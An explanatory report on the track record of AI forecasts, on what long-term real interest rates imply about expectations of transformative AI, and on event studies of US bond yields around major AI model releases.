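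The wording matters even more on Metaculus. The question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in June 2026, from only 17 forecasters. The question's rules require an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge steered the search, so his proof may not qualify.

Allowing for the wait, the panel's 20% for 2030 meant roughly a 20% chance that a proof would appear by the end of 2028. Spread evenly over the three and a half years from the summer of 2025, that implies about an 8% chance of a proof by November 2026. A single miss at 8% isn't damning. It looks worse beside the misses on FrontierMath, but those came from the same surprise about how good AI would become at mathematics.

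### Ranges that can't all be right

Some forecasts can be shown to be poor before the answer is known. Late in 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each, they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) examines the responses to a question about how AI would rank against human contestants in a programming competition. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. If everyone had been well calibrated, about 90% of the ranges would contain it.

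He found the same overconfidence on every question, among both people who expected AGI soon and those who thought language models would never be useful. Anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0% to 100%.

To estimate the size of the mistake, suppose that readers' best guesses follow a bell curve, as does each reader's own uncertainty, with the same width for everyone. For at most half of the 90% ranges to contain any one value, the best guesses must be spread about 2.4 times as widely as a typical reader's own uncertainty. Disagreement between readers would then make up about 86% of the total variation. It makes up about half on LEAP, so that panel's members seem to allow much more for being wrong, though they answered different questions.

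AI Digest's participants could also give 80% ranges. Over the seven questions for which Epoch AI gives figures, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the ideal of 80%. For revenue, 58% did. Only about a third of participants gave a usable range, and people who fill in an optional box are probably more careful than most. They were also forecasting only one year ahead, whereas Carlini's readers had to forecast two to five years ahead, and ranges for AGI have to cover decades.

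### Forecasts that were too fast

A few well-known predictions failed in the other direction. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11, and only one, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, had come true. Geoffrey Hinton had wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

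The ledger's figure of one in five looks far worse than Todd's verdict that company heads predicted progress only slightly too fast, but much of the difference comes from scoring. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true, while Todd's rule of thumb allows a delay of up to a year. The ledger also favors predictions that drew attention, which tend to be the bold ones.

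More careful forecasters have also overshot. AI Digest's readers forecast a score on SWE-bench Verified that was seven points too high. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* put revenue too low, but its team estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. A 2021 review of 64 Metaculus questions on AI, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected too much progress.

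Several years after the 2016 survey of AI researchers, Alexander judged that the experts had got the overall pace of its 32 milestones "just right", so forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. The large underestimates cluster in the periods after 2021 when language models improved quickly. Someone who now shifts every forecast earlier by a fixed amount is assuming that the next few years will resemble those periods.

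### From a short-term record to a long-term date

LEAP's median expert expected AI systems to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but they passed that level in at most about a quarter of the expected time. Shortening the panel's wait for AGI by the same factor would move its date from 2050 to about 2032. This correction assumes that whatever made the panel's forecast too slow on a mathematics test applies equally to every desk job in the economy.

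Most of the scored questions track the improvement of large language models, so the misses aren't independent. They still suggest a habit of underestimating progress, because forecasters were too low in 2021, in 2022 and again in 2025, with time to learn in between. That is better evidence of a habit than misses on any number of benchmarks from the same summer. If AGI depends on the same trend, the shared error is also relevant to forecasts of its arrival. This argument holds for the next few years of capability, but it is weaker for dates that depend on robots, data from outside computing or the behaviour of institutions.

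Benchmarks also measure something much narrower than economic effects. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. After the Riemann proof, Understanding AI raised the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Revenue is the best evidence that models are useful beyond benchmarks, since customers pay for usefulness and their spending grew even faster than optimists expected. But Todd points out that most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment by now. Forecasters who expect transformative AI late can therefore claim to have been right about the outcome that matters most to them, though people who expect it in the 2030s made the same forecast.

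The choice of questions also skews the record. Organisers need something they can measure within a year or two, so they tend to ask about tests that AI models can take and whose scores still have room to rise. They rarely ask about slow or messy matters, such as whether companies reorganise their work around AI. The tournament's organisers fixed their questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers, which helps. But 134 of the 172 questions, including those most relevant to AGI, were still open when the Institute published its scores.

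The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' scores on the tournament's 38 questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so a reader couldn't use the scores to choose between more and less worried forecasters. This doesn't prove that short-term skill is worthless for long-term questions, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and the participants were of fairly similar ability, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Epoch AI's comparison is more relevant because it used AI benchmarks and AI dates, and there, too, people with early and late dates scored about the same.

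Forecasters who are accurate on one kind of question can be less accurate on another that looks similar. AI forecasting systems now match the best people on ordinary questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested systems from about a year ago on conditional questions ("if this party wins, what happens to the economy?"), they did significantly worse, according to Astral Codex Ten. Nobody can run the equivalent test for AGI dates. Grace and colleagues were more hopeful in 2017, arguing that progress in computing and several other technologies has been regular enough over long periods for experts to extrapolate. The trend rule did well in the tournament, which supports their view for short horizons, at least while the trend lasts.

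Another batch of the tournament's questions comes due in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters, by about 1.09 to one.

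## What long-term interest rates say about transformative AI

Most people who name a date for transformative AI have no money riding on it. Anyone who buys a 30-year bond, however, is betting on how useful money will be to them over the next 30 years. In January 2023 three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, used this to work out what investors must believe about AI. Their title refers to the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors collectively know. The argument has three premises:

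- Transformative AI would make people far richer, or kill them.
- People who expect to be far richer or dead save less, and scarcer savings mean higher real interest rates.
- Long-term real interest rates are not high.

The real rate on 30-year American government bonds rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either don't expect transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years or are badly wrong.

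According to this argument, interest rates rise whether people expect AI to cause rapid growth or extinction. This makes rates easier to interpret than share prices, because rapid growth might raise a company's profits but extinction would make its shares worthless.

### The formula

The second premise comes from a standard formula for the real interest rate:

r = δ + m + γg − ½γ²s²

- r is the real interest rate.
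- δ is impatience, or how much less people value something for each year they have to wait for it.
- m is the yearly probability of extinction.
- γ is risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone whose income doubles values an extra dollar half as much.
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, and s² is the variance of that growth.

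*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives the formula in a different notation that combines impatience and extinction risk.

If impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 1, and there is no uncertainty or risk of extinction, consumption growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year. Consumption growth of 30% would imply a real rate of 31%. Real rates in their data never went above 5%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add one percentage point to the real rate.

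The last term is negative because people save more when the future is uncertain, since an extra dollar helps most if things turn out badly. The effect is small in ordinary times. With risk aversion of 2 and a standard deviation of growth of 2%, the term lowers the rate by 0.08 percentage points. If the standard deviation rises to 10%, it lowers the rate by 2 points, enough to cancel the effect of an extra percentage point of expected growth. News that makes AI look both more promising and less predictable could therefore leave interest rates roughly unchanged.

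### Growth and interest rates across countries

In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using professional forecasters' ten-year growth forecasts. For 14 countries, they took real rates from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. For a larger sample drawn from 89 countries, they estimated real rates by subtracting forecasters' expected inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds.

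Where expected growth was one percentage point higher, the real rate was about 0.6 points higher on inflation-linked bonds and about 0.2 points higher in the larger sample. The paper gives more weight to changes over time because they are less sensitive to errors in the level of rates. On average, the real rate rose by about half a point when expected growth rose by one point. That is half the effect in the 31% example, but growth of 30% would still imply rates far above any in the data.

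Earlier studies had mostly found a weak or negative link. Chow and colleagues attribute this to how those studies estimated expected inflation, usually from past inflation. In September 2023, for example, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, but forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. Using the past figure would have made the real rate look one percentage point too low.

Expected growth explains only a small part of the variation in interest rates. It accounts for at most 27% of the differences among inflation-linked bonds, 1% of those in the larger sample, and 10% of the changes over time. Chow and colleagues accept that many other factors must affect real rates, but argue that growth of 30% would outweigh them.

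The evidence that growth expectations cause higher rates is less clear. The 2023 draft was meant to test this using announcements of new patents, but that part was unfinished. By December 2024, the abstract of the paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, stated that higher growth expectations do cause higher real rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes the latest version, from June 2026, more cautiously, as finding a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth.

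Real rates have risen since the pandemic. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of the "natural" real rate, the short-term rate that would hold once temporary shocks had passed, have gone up by about one percentage point since 2020. But real rates are still well below where they were at the start of the 1990s productivity boom, and they rose further during that boom, according to a 2026 analysis by Matthew Klein, who writes the newsletter The Overshoot. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

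### How far could AI raise a yield?

The 31% figure is based on the assumption that everyone is certain of rapid growth. If investors thought such growth was only possible, interest rates would rise much less, and the size of the rise has a simple upper limit.

Suppose money has a probability p of becoming worthless before a bond matures in T years, either because everyone is dead or because everyone already has all they want. If nothing changes otherwise, the bond is worth 1 − p times as much to a buyer as before. Its continuously compounded yield is −ln(price)/T, where the price is per dollar paid at maturity, so the yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/T.

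| Chance that money becomes worthless before the bond matures | Rise in a 10-year yield | Rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16 points | 5.4 points |

These figures are upper limits, because the value of a dollar to its owner can't fall below zero. If AI made everyone ten times richer instead, an extra dollar would keep a tenth of its value at a risk aversion of 1. A 20% chance of this would add 0.66 points to the 30-year yield, nearly as much as the 0.74 points added by a 20% chance of extinction.

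Using average growth in the formula and ignoring uncertainty overstates how much the prospect of AI raises the real rate. Suppose growth has a 20% chance of being 30% a year for the next 30 years and an 80% chance of staying at 2%, for an average of 7.6%. With the earlier values for impatience and risk aversion, the formula gives a real rate of 8.6%, which is 5.6 percentage points higher than without AI. But buyers get almost no benefit from the bond's payment if growth is 30%, so nearly all of the bond's value comes from the cases in which growth stays at 2%. The correct yield is about 3.74%, or 0.74 points higher than without AI.

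Wachter and Wachter reach a similar result in a 2026 model based on technology companies' spending on AI. They estimate that this spending implies long-run growth of about 7% a year, but with a lot of risk. With risk aversion of 3, the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point. So investors could be very optimistic about AI on average without moving interest rates much.

Shorter-term bonds are more informative if the event is close. An investor who sees a 50% chance that money becomes worthless within ten years should demand a yield 6.9 percentage points higher on a ten-year bond, a rise too large to miss. Bond prices clearly don't reflect such a view. But many people who expect AGI within ten years don't expect it to make money worthless that soon. If they put the chance of that at 10%, the ten-year yield should rise by only about one percentage point.

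### What else moves long-term rates

A rise of 0.74 percentage points would be easy to miss amid larger movements in interest rates. In surveys of professional forecasters, the natural rate fell by just over two points before the pandemic and then recovered about one. Christensen and Rudebusch attribute much of the earlier fall to slower productivity growth, ageing populations and heavy saving in emerging economies. Longer retirements still push rates down by encouraging people to save, while growing government debt pushes them up.

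In an extreme case from autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%. A buyer who held it to the end would get back only about 30% of the purchasing power they had put in. The simple formula gives a yield of 3% with growth of 2%, so other forces were holding the yield down by more than five points. Pension funds and insurers often buy long bonds to match payments they have already promised, whatever they think about growth or AI.

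Government bonds also carry a "convenience yield", the return that investors give up in exchange for safety and easy resale. According to the NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty*, it is typically 10 to 40 basis points for American bonds. If it fell from 40 to 10, the bonds' yield would rise by 0.3 percentage points, as much as it would from a 9% chance that money becomes worthless within 30 years. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that the premium investors pay for the safety of American government debt has eroded.

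Inflation also makes real interest rates harder to measure. Yields on ordinary bonds include compensation for the risk that inflation turns out higher than expected. Inflation-linked bonds remove most of this risk, but they are harder to sell, and American ones also guarantee the return of at least the original principal if prices fall. Investors who expect AI to make goods much cheaper might pay extra for that guarantee, which would lower the measured real yield.

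Expectations about AI could in principle explain the one-point rise since 2020. A constant 1% yearly chance that money becomes worthless, which amounts to a 26% chance over 30 years, would add one point. But Christensen and Rudebusch found no sign of an AI effect when they added up rate changes around news events. Fiscal news accounted for about a fifth of the rise and central bank meetings for none of it, while rates fell around AI releases. They call the rise a puzzle. However, their method could miss beliefs about AI that spread gradually between releases.

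Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Governor Michael Barr expects higher real rates, because companies will borrow to invest in AI and households that expect higher wages will save less. Kevin Warsh, the chair, calls AI "structurally disinflationary". He and Stephen Miran, who made a similar case as a governor, think it will let the economy expand without overheating, so the Fed can keep rates lower for some time. Long-term yields depend partly on the short-term rates investors expect, so this disagreement affects them too.

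### Rival models of AI and interest rates

Chow and colleagues' formula represents the economy as a single person who gets richer or dies. Models with different kinds of people can produce much higher or lower interest rates.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that transformative AI will replace all human workers and that each household will get a share of the AI labour in proportion to the capital it owns. Households therefore compete to own more capital than each other before AI arrives. A household that lends money instead of buying capital falls behind, so it demands a higher interest rate.

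With arrival dates based on Metaculus's AGI forecast, the one-year real rate in this model is 16.3%, compared with 3.1% if there is no race. With later dates based on estimates by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the one-year rate is 9.9%. The 30-year rate is above 12% in both cases. Without the race, it is 5.7% with the Metaculus dates and 7.2% with Cotra's, both well above the rate of just under 3% when nobody expects transformative AI.

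In the model, households competing for a share of AI labour begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. Because they all start with the same wealth, their efforts to get ahead cancel out. The high rates depend on capital counting towards a household's share of AI labour while bonds don't. If bonds counted too, lenders would need no compensation for falling behind, and the rush to save would probably lower rates instead.

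Maresca's newer model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, gives almost the opposite result. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero, and the expected extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets. The people whose choices set the price of safe bonds may gain little from this and may earn less from their work, so they have more reason to save even as the economy booms.

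Chow and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect investors' beliefs weighted by wealth, so even if only a small elite became very rich, its reduced desire to save would dominate. They also doubted that growth above 30% was possible without benefits for the whole economy. Their argument works if the future winners are major buyers of bonds, but Maresca's result is more plausible if the winners keep nearly everything in shares while worried workers and their pension funds buy the bonds. Growth in the 2026 model also reaches only 11%, and it is easier to doubt that everyone would gain at that rate than at 30%.

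In the model in Caballero's *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), interest rates fall because the owners of AI save more as they get richer. They get richer because AI does work that people used to do, which moves income to the owners of capital from workers, who spend everything they earn. The long-run interest rate is ρ/(1 + θW), where ρ is the owners' impatience, W is their wealth and θ measures how strongly wealth encourages saving. If ρ is 4%, for example, the rate falls from 2% to 1% as θW rises from 1 to 3.

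Rates in this model stay relatively high early in the boom and drop sharply later. Caballero adds in a later abstract that temporary optimism raises the real rate at first, because companies want to invest. A 30-year yield could hide both phases. If investors expect ten years at 4% followed by twenty at 1%, and want no extra reward for risk, the yield is about 2%, which would look ordinary even though they expected a huge transformation.

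Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that faster growth makes government debt safer. The government repays its debt from future taxes, which rise with the economy. According to figures in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?* (2026), revenue grows slightly faster than GDP. A 1-point increase in productivity growth would raise the fundamental value of the debt by 108%, while a 1-point decrease would lower it by 87%. If both were equally likely, the value would rise by 10.5% on average, so bondholders can benefit from greater uncertainty about growth as well as from faster growth.

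This effect could cancel out the rise in American government bond yields that follows from Chow and colleagues' argument, but it concerns the government's ability to pay, not people's desire to save. Economists could separate the two by comparing government yields with those on equally safe private debt. If AI only improved the government's finances, government yields should fall relative to private ones.

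There are also simpler reasons why expecting to be richer might not make people save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that if growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, an extra dollar may remain valuable however rich they become. They also accept that growth wouldn't affect saving if people cared only about how much they consume relative to others. In both cases the prospect of extinction would still raise rates, so these exceptions weaken only the claim that growth from AI would raise them.

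### Would people facing extinction save less?

Someone who borrows heavily and spends the money because they expect human extinction soon will be ruined if it doesn't happen. A sensible person might therefore plan as if they will survive, since their savings matter only if they do. If most people think this way, fear of extinction will barely move interest rates.

The argument holds even if saving falls only slightly. Suppose a person divides her income between today and old age, earns no interest, values the two periods equally and has a risk aversion of 1. If she is certain to survive to old age, she saves 50% of her income. If she has an 80% chance of surviving, she saves 44%. She still provides for old age, but a society of people like her would have noticeably less to lend.

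Some evidence suggests that people behave like this when their own lives are at stake. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives and led people to save more and spend more on education. In another study, people who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life considerably, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Americans who are pessimistic about their own survival also save less, even after adjusting for income and education.

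There is much less evidence about threats to everyone. One study of 19 rich countries in the 1980s found a suggestive link between greater fear of nuclear war and lower national saving, but the countries differed in many other ways. In theory, the risk of extinction should reduce saving more than a personal illness does, because no children would be left to inherit. But people may find an abstract risk from AI much harder to act on than a medical diagnosis.

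Fear of a catastrophe that people would survive would instead lower long-term interest rates. If AI caused a depression or a war that left people poor, a bond that still paid out would be very valuable, so investors who feared this would accept a lower yield in advance. An investor who is worried about AI but unsure how bad it could get therefore has reasons both to sell bonds and to buy them.

### Could anyone profit from correcting the rate?

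Chow and colleagues estimated that if bond investors were wrong about AI, at least $1 trillion in profit was available in the American government bond market alone. They suggested capturing some of it by betting that real rates would rise or by borrowing while rates were low.

To bet on higher rates, a trader can borrow a long-term bond, sell it and hope to buy it back for less. If the bond makes a single payment in 30 years, a one-point rise in yield cuts its price by about a quarter, which would bring a large profit. But a one-point fall raises the price by about a third, and the trader must then put up more collateral or close the position at a loss. Even a trader who correctly predicts transformative AI in 2035 could run out of money in 2028 if rates fall first.

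The trade pays only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. Suppose the trader sees a 20% chance that money becomes worthless within 30 years and everyone else sees none. If they all adopted her view tomorrow, the bond's price would fall by 20%. If it took them ten years, she would earn at most about 2% a year before costs. If they changed their minds only in the final weeks, she would have almost no time to spend her profit. A professional fund manager has even less reason to try, since he could lose his job for betting too early and might not benefit even if he were right.

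Borrowing avoids the problem of late payment, because the borrower can spend the money or give it away before AI could make it worthless. Chow and colleagues thought this especially attractive for philanthropists who wanted to fund AI safety work.

But few people can borrow as cheaply as a government. Suppose someone would be indifferent between borrowing and lending at the government's rate, except that she sees a 20% chance that money becomes worthless within 30 years. A 30-year loan repaid in one sum is worth taking only if its interest rate is less than 0.74 percentage points above the government's. If she put the chance at 50%, the limit would be 2.3 points, which still rules out most loans without collateral. Someone who expects transformative AI very soon could justify a much higher rate, but lenders won't advance her decades of income on the expectation that AI will make her rich.

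Because of these limits, a minority of investors can be convinced that transformative AI is near without moving the market much. Chow and colleagues use the rough rule that prices reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs. If investors with 10% of all wealth see a 50% chance that money becomes worthless within 30 years, and the rest see no chance, the average is 5%, which adds only 0.17 percentage points to the 30-year yield. The investors with the strongest views may never trade long-term bonds at all, and may instead keep most of their wealth in AI shares because those are a better bet on rapid growth.

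Existing bonds would lose roughly $1 trillion in value if investors across the market came to expect transformative AI soon, but early sellers would collect only a small part of that. The $1 trillion therefore overstates the incentive to correct the price. A profit also wouldn't prove the sellers right about AI, because the same trade makes money if government debt pushes rates up.

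## Bond yields around AI model releases

Too many forces affect long-term interest rates for their level to reveal much about AI. Changes around known dates may be easier to interpret, and economists call a comparison of this kind an event study. If investors learn something about the future of AI from a new model, bond yields should move around its release, while the effects of inflation, government borrowing and other influences should roughly average out over enough releases. Andrews and Farboodi ran an event study on American government bonds and found that long-term yields fall around releases. According to Chow and colleagues' formula, yields should instead rise if a release makes investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

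### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main series of models, from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. One date was in 2022, six were in 2023, seven in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four laboratories because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' comparisons of answers.

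The study tracks yields for 15 or 30 trading days before and after each release. It includes the days before because some outsiders see models early, as METR did when it received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. In simple averages over the longer window, yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. For a ten-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity, a 10-basis-point fall in yield raises the price by about 1%.

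The longer windows overlap. Each covers 61 trading days, so 30 of them add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800. The average trading day therefore falls in more than two windows. In 2025 the average day falls in about four, and every trading day that year falls in at least one.

Because the periods around releases overlap, a simple average would count the same day's fall in yields several times. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression that treats each day's change in yield as the sum of effects from nearby releases. If a day comes three days after one release and ten days before another, its predicted change is the usual effect three days after a release plus the usual effect ten days before one. Adding up the estimated effects for all 61 days gives the total change around a typical release. The method works fully only if every release has the same effect, so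 GPT-4 would have to move yields as much as Grok 1.5. The researchers consider it imperfect but better than ignoring the overlap.

### Could it be chance?

Bond yields move a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose the daily changes in a yield are random, with a standard deviation of 6 basis points. Over 30 trading days, the standard deviation of the total change is about 33 basis points. For the average across 30 separate releases, it is about 6. An average fall of 10 basis points would then be 1.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. Overlapping windows provide less information than separate ones, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

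One of Andrews and Farboodi's two main tests is a permutation test. A computer repeats the analysis 5,000 times, each time replacing the real release dates with random trading days and keeping the number in each year the same. The p-value is the share of these results at least as extreme as the real one, doubled because yields could have moved in either direction. The test assumes that release dates are as good as random within each year, which may not hold because laboratories watch each other. For example, OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models within a single week in November 2025.

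The time-shift test keeps the real release dates, including such clusters, and slides the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If releases affect yields, the correct alignment should give a more extreme result than most of the false ones. The test assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period, but it makes no assumption about how laboratories choose their release dates. It needs 199 trading days of data after each release, so it leaves out the eight most recent ones and is less likely to detect a real effect.

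The researchers test many maturities of both ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds, so some results will look significant by chance. They correct for this by comparing the most extreme result across all the bonds with the most extreme result in each fake set. The table shows the corrected p-values and splits the releases by whether the median date on Metaculus's question about general AI moved earlier or later around them.

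| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| AGI date moved earlier (17) | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| AGI date moved earlier | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| AGI date moved later (13) | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| AGI date moved later | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

If releases had no effect and their dates were random, a result as extreme as the one in the top row would occur 3.9% of the time with the short window. No other p-value for all releases is below the usual 5% threshold. Because there are two windows to choose from, the p-values also need correcting, most simply by doubling the smaller one for each test, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The evidence that yields fall on average across all releases is therefore only suggestive.

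### When the AGI date moved earlier

Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the AGI date moved earlier, and didn't change significantly around releases in the other group. This doesn't prove that the groups differ. Assuming the same daily noise as before, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 12 basis points.

Andrews and Farboodi also test the link more directly by ranking the 30 releases twice, once by the change in the AGI date and once by the change in yields. With the short window, the correlation between the rankings is about 0.5 for the ten-year yield and 0.6 for its inflation-linked equivalent, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. Yields tended to fall more when the AGI date moved earlier by a larger amount. With the longer window, the correlations drop to about 0.15 and 0.22, and the p-value rises to 0.441.

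The p-value of 0.003 probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The test treats the 30 releases as independent observations, but Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out a day apart, so their yield and Metaculus changes are nearly the same. The Metaculus median is also a noisy measure of what bond investors learned, because it can move when the mix of recent forecasters changes.

Yields don't rise when forecasts of AGI move later, though they should if they fall when forecasts move earlier. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 releases in the second group may have been good news by other measures. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. But it was already above 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further,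 so almost all of this evidence comes from the first year.

The fall in yields around the 17 releases held up in several other checks. Yields still fell when the researchers removed any one, two or three dates, although removing certain pairs or trios made the fall statistically insignificant. This check matters because GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Yields also fell after the researchers adjusted for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they looked separately at 2022–23, 2024 and 2025, though each period had only three to nine such releases. At long maturities, the fall was still significant when the researchers drew the fake dates only from days with other scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or technology conferences.

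Corporate bond yields followed a similar pattern, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly changed about as much as they would around random dates, whichever way the AGI date moved. Nvidia sells chips to several of the laboratories, so news of faster progress should help it. But its shares can move several per cent in a day, and a study of 30 releases could easily miss a gain of that size. Trading volume in government bonds was also normal.

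### What investors would have to believe

Andrews and Farboodi infer investors' beliefs from forward rates, the rates implied today for lending between two future dates, which they calculate from inflation-linked bonds. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth would lower distant forward rates more than nearer ones, because the uncertainty compounds over time. Lower expected growth would lower them all by the same amount, as would a lower chance of an extreme event (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters). Around releases, forward rates fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates, with almost no difference between nearer and more distant ones.

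If beliefs about extreme events explain the whole fall in yields, the average release lowered the perceived yearly probability of such an event by 0.098 percentage points. If beliefs about growth explain it, the average release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points. The second figure is half the first because, at the assumed risk aversion of 2, each point of expected growth changes the interest rate by two points.

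The calculation rests on assumptions that Andrews and Farboodi call restrictive. A single typical investor represents everyone, and people can insure against every risk. AI changes the growth rate by a constant amount starting ten years in the future, the extreme event is equally likely in each later year, and the growth change and the extreme event are independent. Andrews and Farboodi point out, for example, that more effective AI might bring both faster growth and an earlier extreme event.

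Another of their checks, which needs fewer assumptions, compares ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity. If only the chance of an extreme event had changed, both should have gained the same percentage in price, because both would be worthless after the event. But ordinary bonds gained more at maturities of nine years and longer, though the difference was only marginally significant. Something else, perhaps lower expected inflation, must then explain at least part of the fall in yields.

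Taken literally, the calculation means that AI releases which brought AGI closer made investors expect slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes. The rival economic models avoid this odd conclusion by allowing yields to fall on good news. In one of them, from *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, faster growth makes government debt safer. The paper reports that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15 days around 17 releases, and estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would lower yields by about 70 basis points. On that estimate, investors needed to raise their growth forecasts by only 0.013 points to produce the fall.

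Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation in other prices. The cost of insuring against an American government default showed no strong pattern around releases. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened around the 17 releases, but it didn't. However, AI news might have made some companies' debt safer too, which would hide the effect.

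### An implausible total

Over 30 releases, the belief changes add up to a very large shift, either 1.47 percentage points of yearly growth or 2.93 points in the yearly probability of an extreme event. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors in late 2022 would have needed to put the yearly chance of an extreme event at 2.93% or more from about 2032 onward. They would have needed to believe this, which amounts to at least a 45% chance over 20 years, when most of them had barely heard of large language models.

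The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), had the same problem. Andrews and Farboodi examined 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 and found that yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. Their model implied a total drop of 1.98 percentage points in the yearly probability of "doom" or "bliss", which they wrote "seems like a large effect". Björkegren calculated that releases in those two years would have left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than without them, when the average yield was around 4.25%. At 10 basis points each, 30 releases would have lowered yields by 3 percentage points.

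Part of the 2026 total comes from double counting. The belief calculation uses simple averages around each release instead of the regression, so multiplying by 30 counts a day four times if it lies in four windows. Dividing by the average overlap of about 2.3 would reduce the 2.93 points to about 1.3, which still means a 23% chance over 20 years. Beliefs could also have moved back between releases, as Björkegren notes, but the longer windows left no time between releases in 2025.

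### Open and closed models

The laboratories in the 2026 study mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can use them but not download them. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. These include models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, as well as Google's Gemma series and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The sample has 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed.

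The study uses a similar regression with 15 trading days on each side of a release. After allowing for the general trend, the 30-year yield had fallen 17.6 basis points by the end of the window around releases of closed models (p = 0.01) and risen 12.8 around releases of open ones (p = 0.06). When Björkegren pools all the releases, the two effects roughly cancel out.

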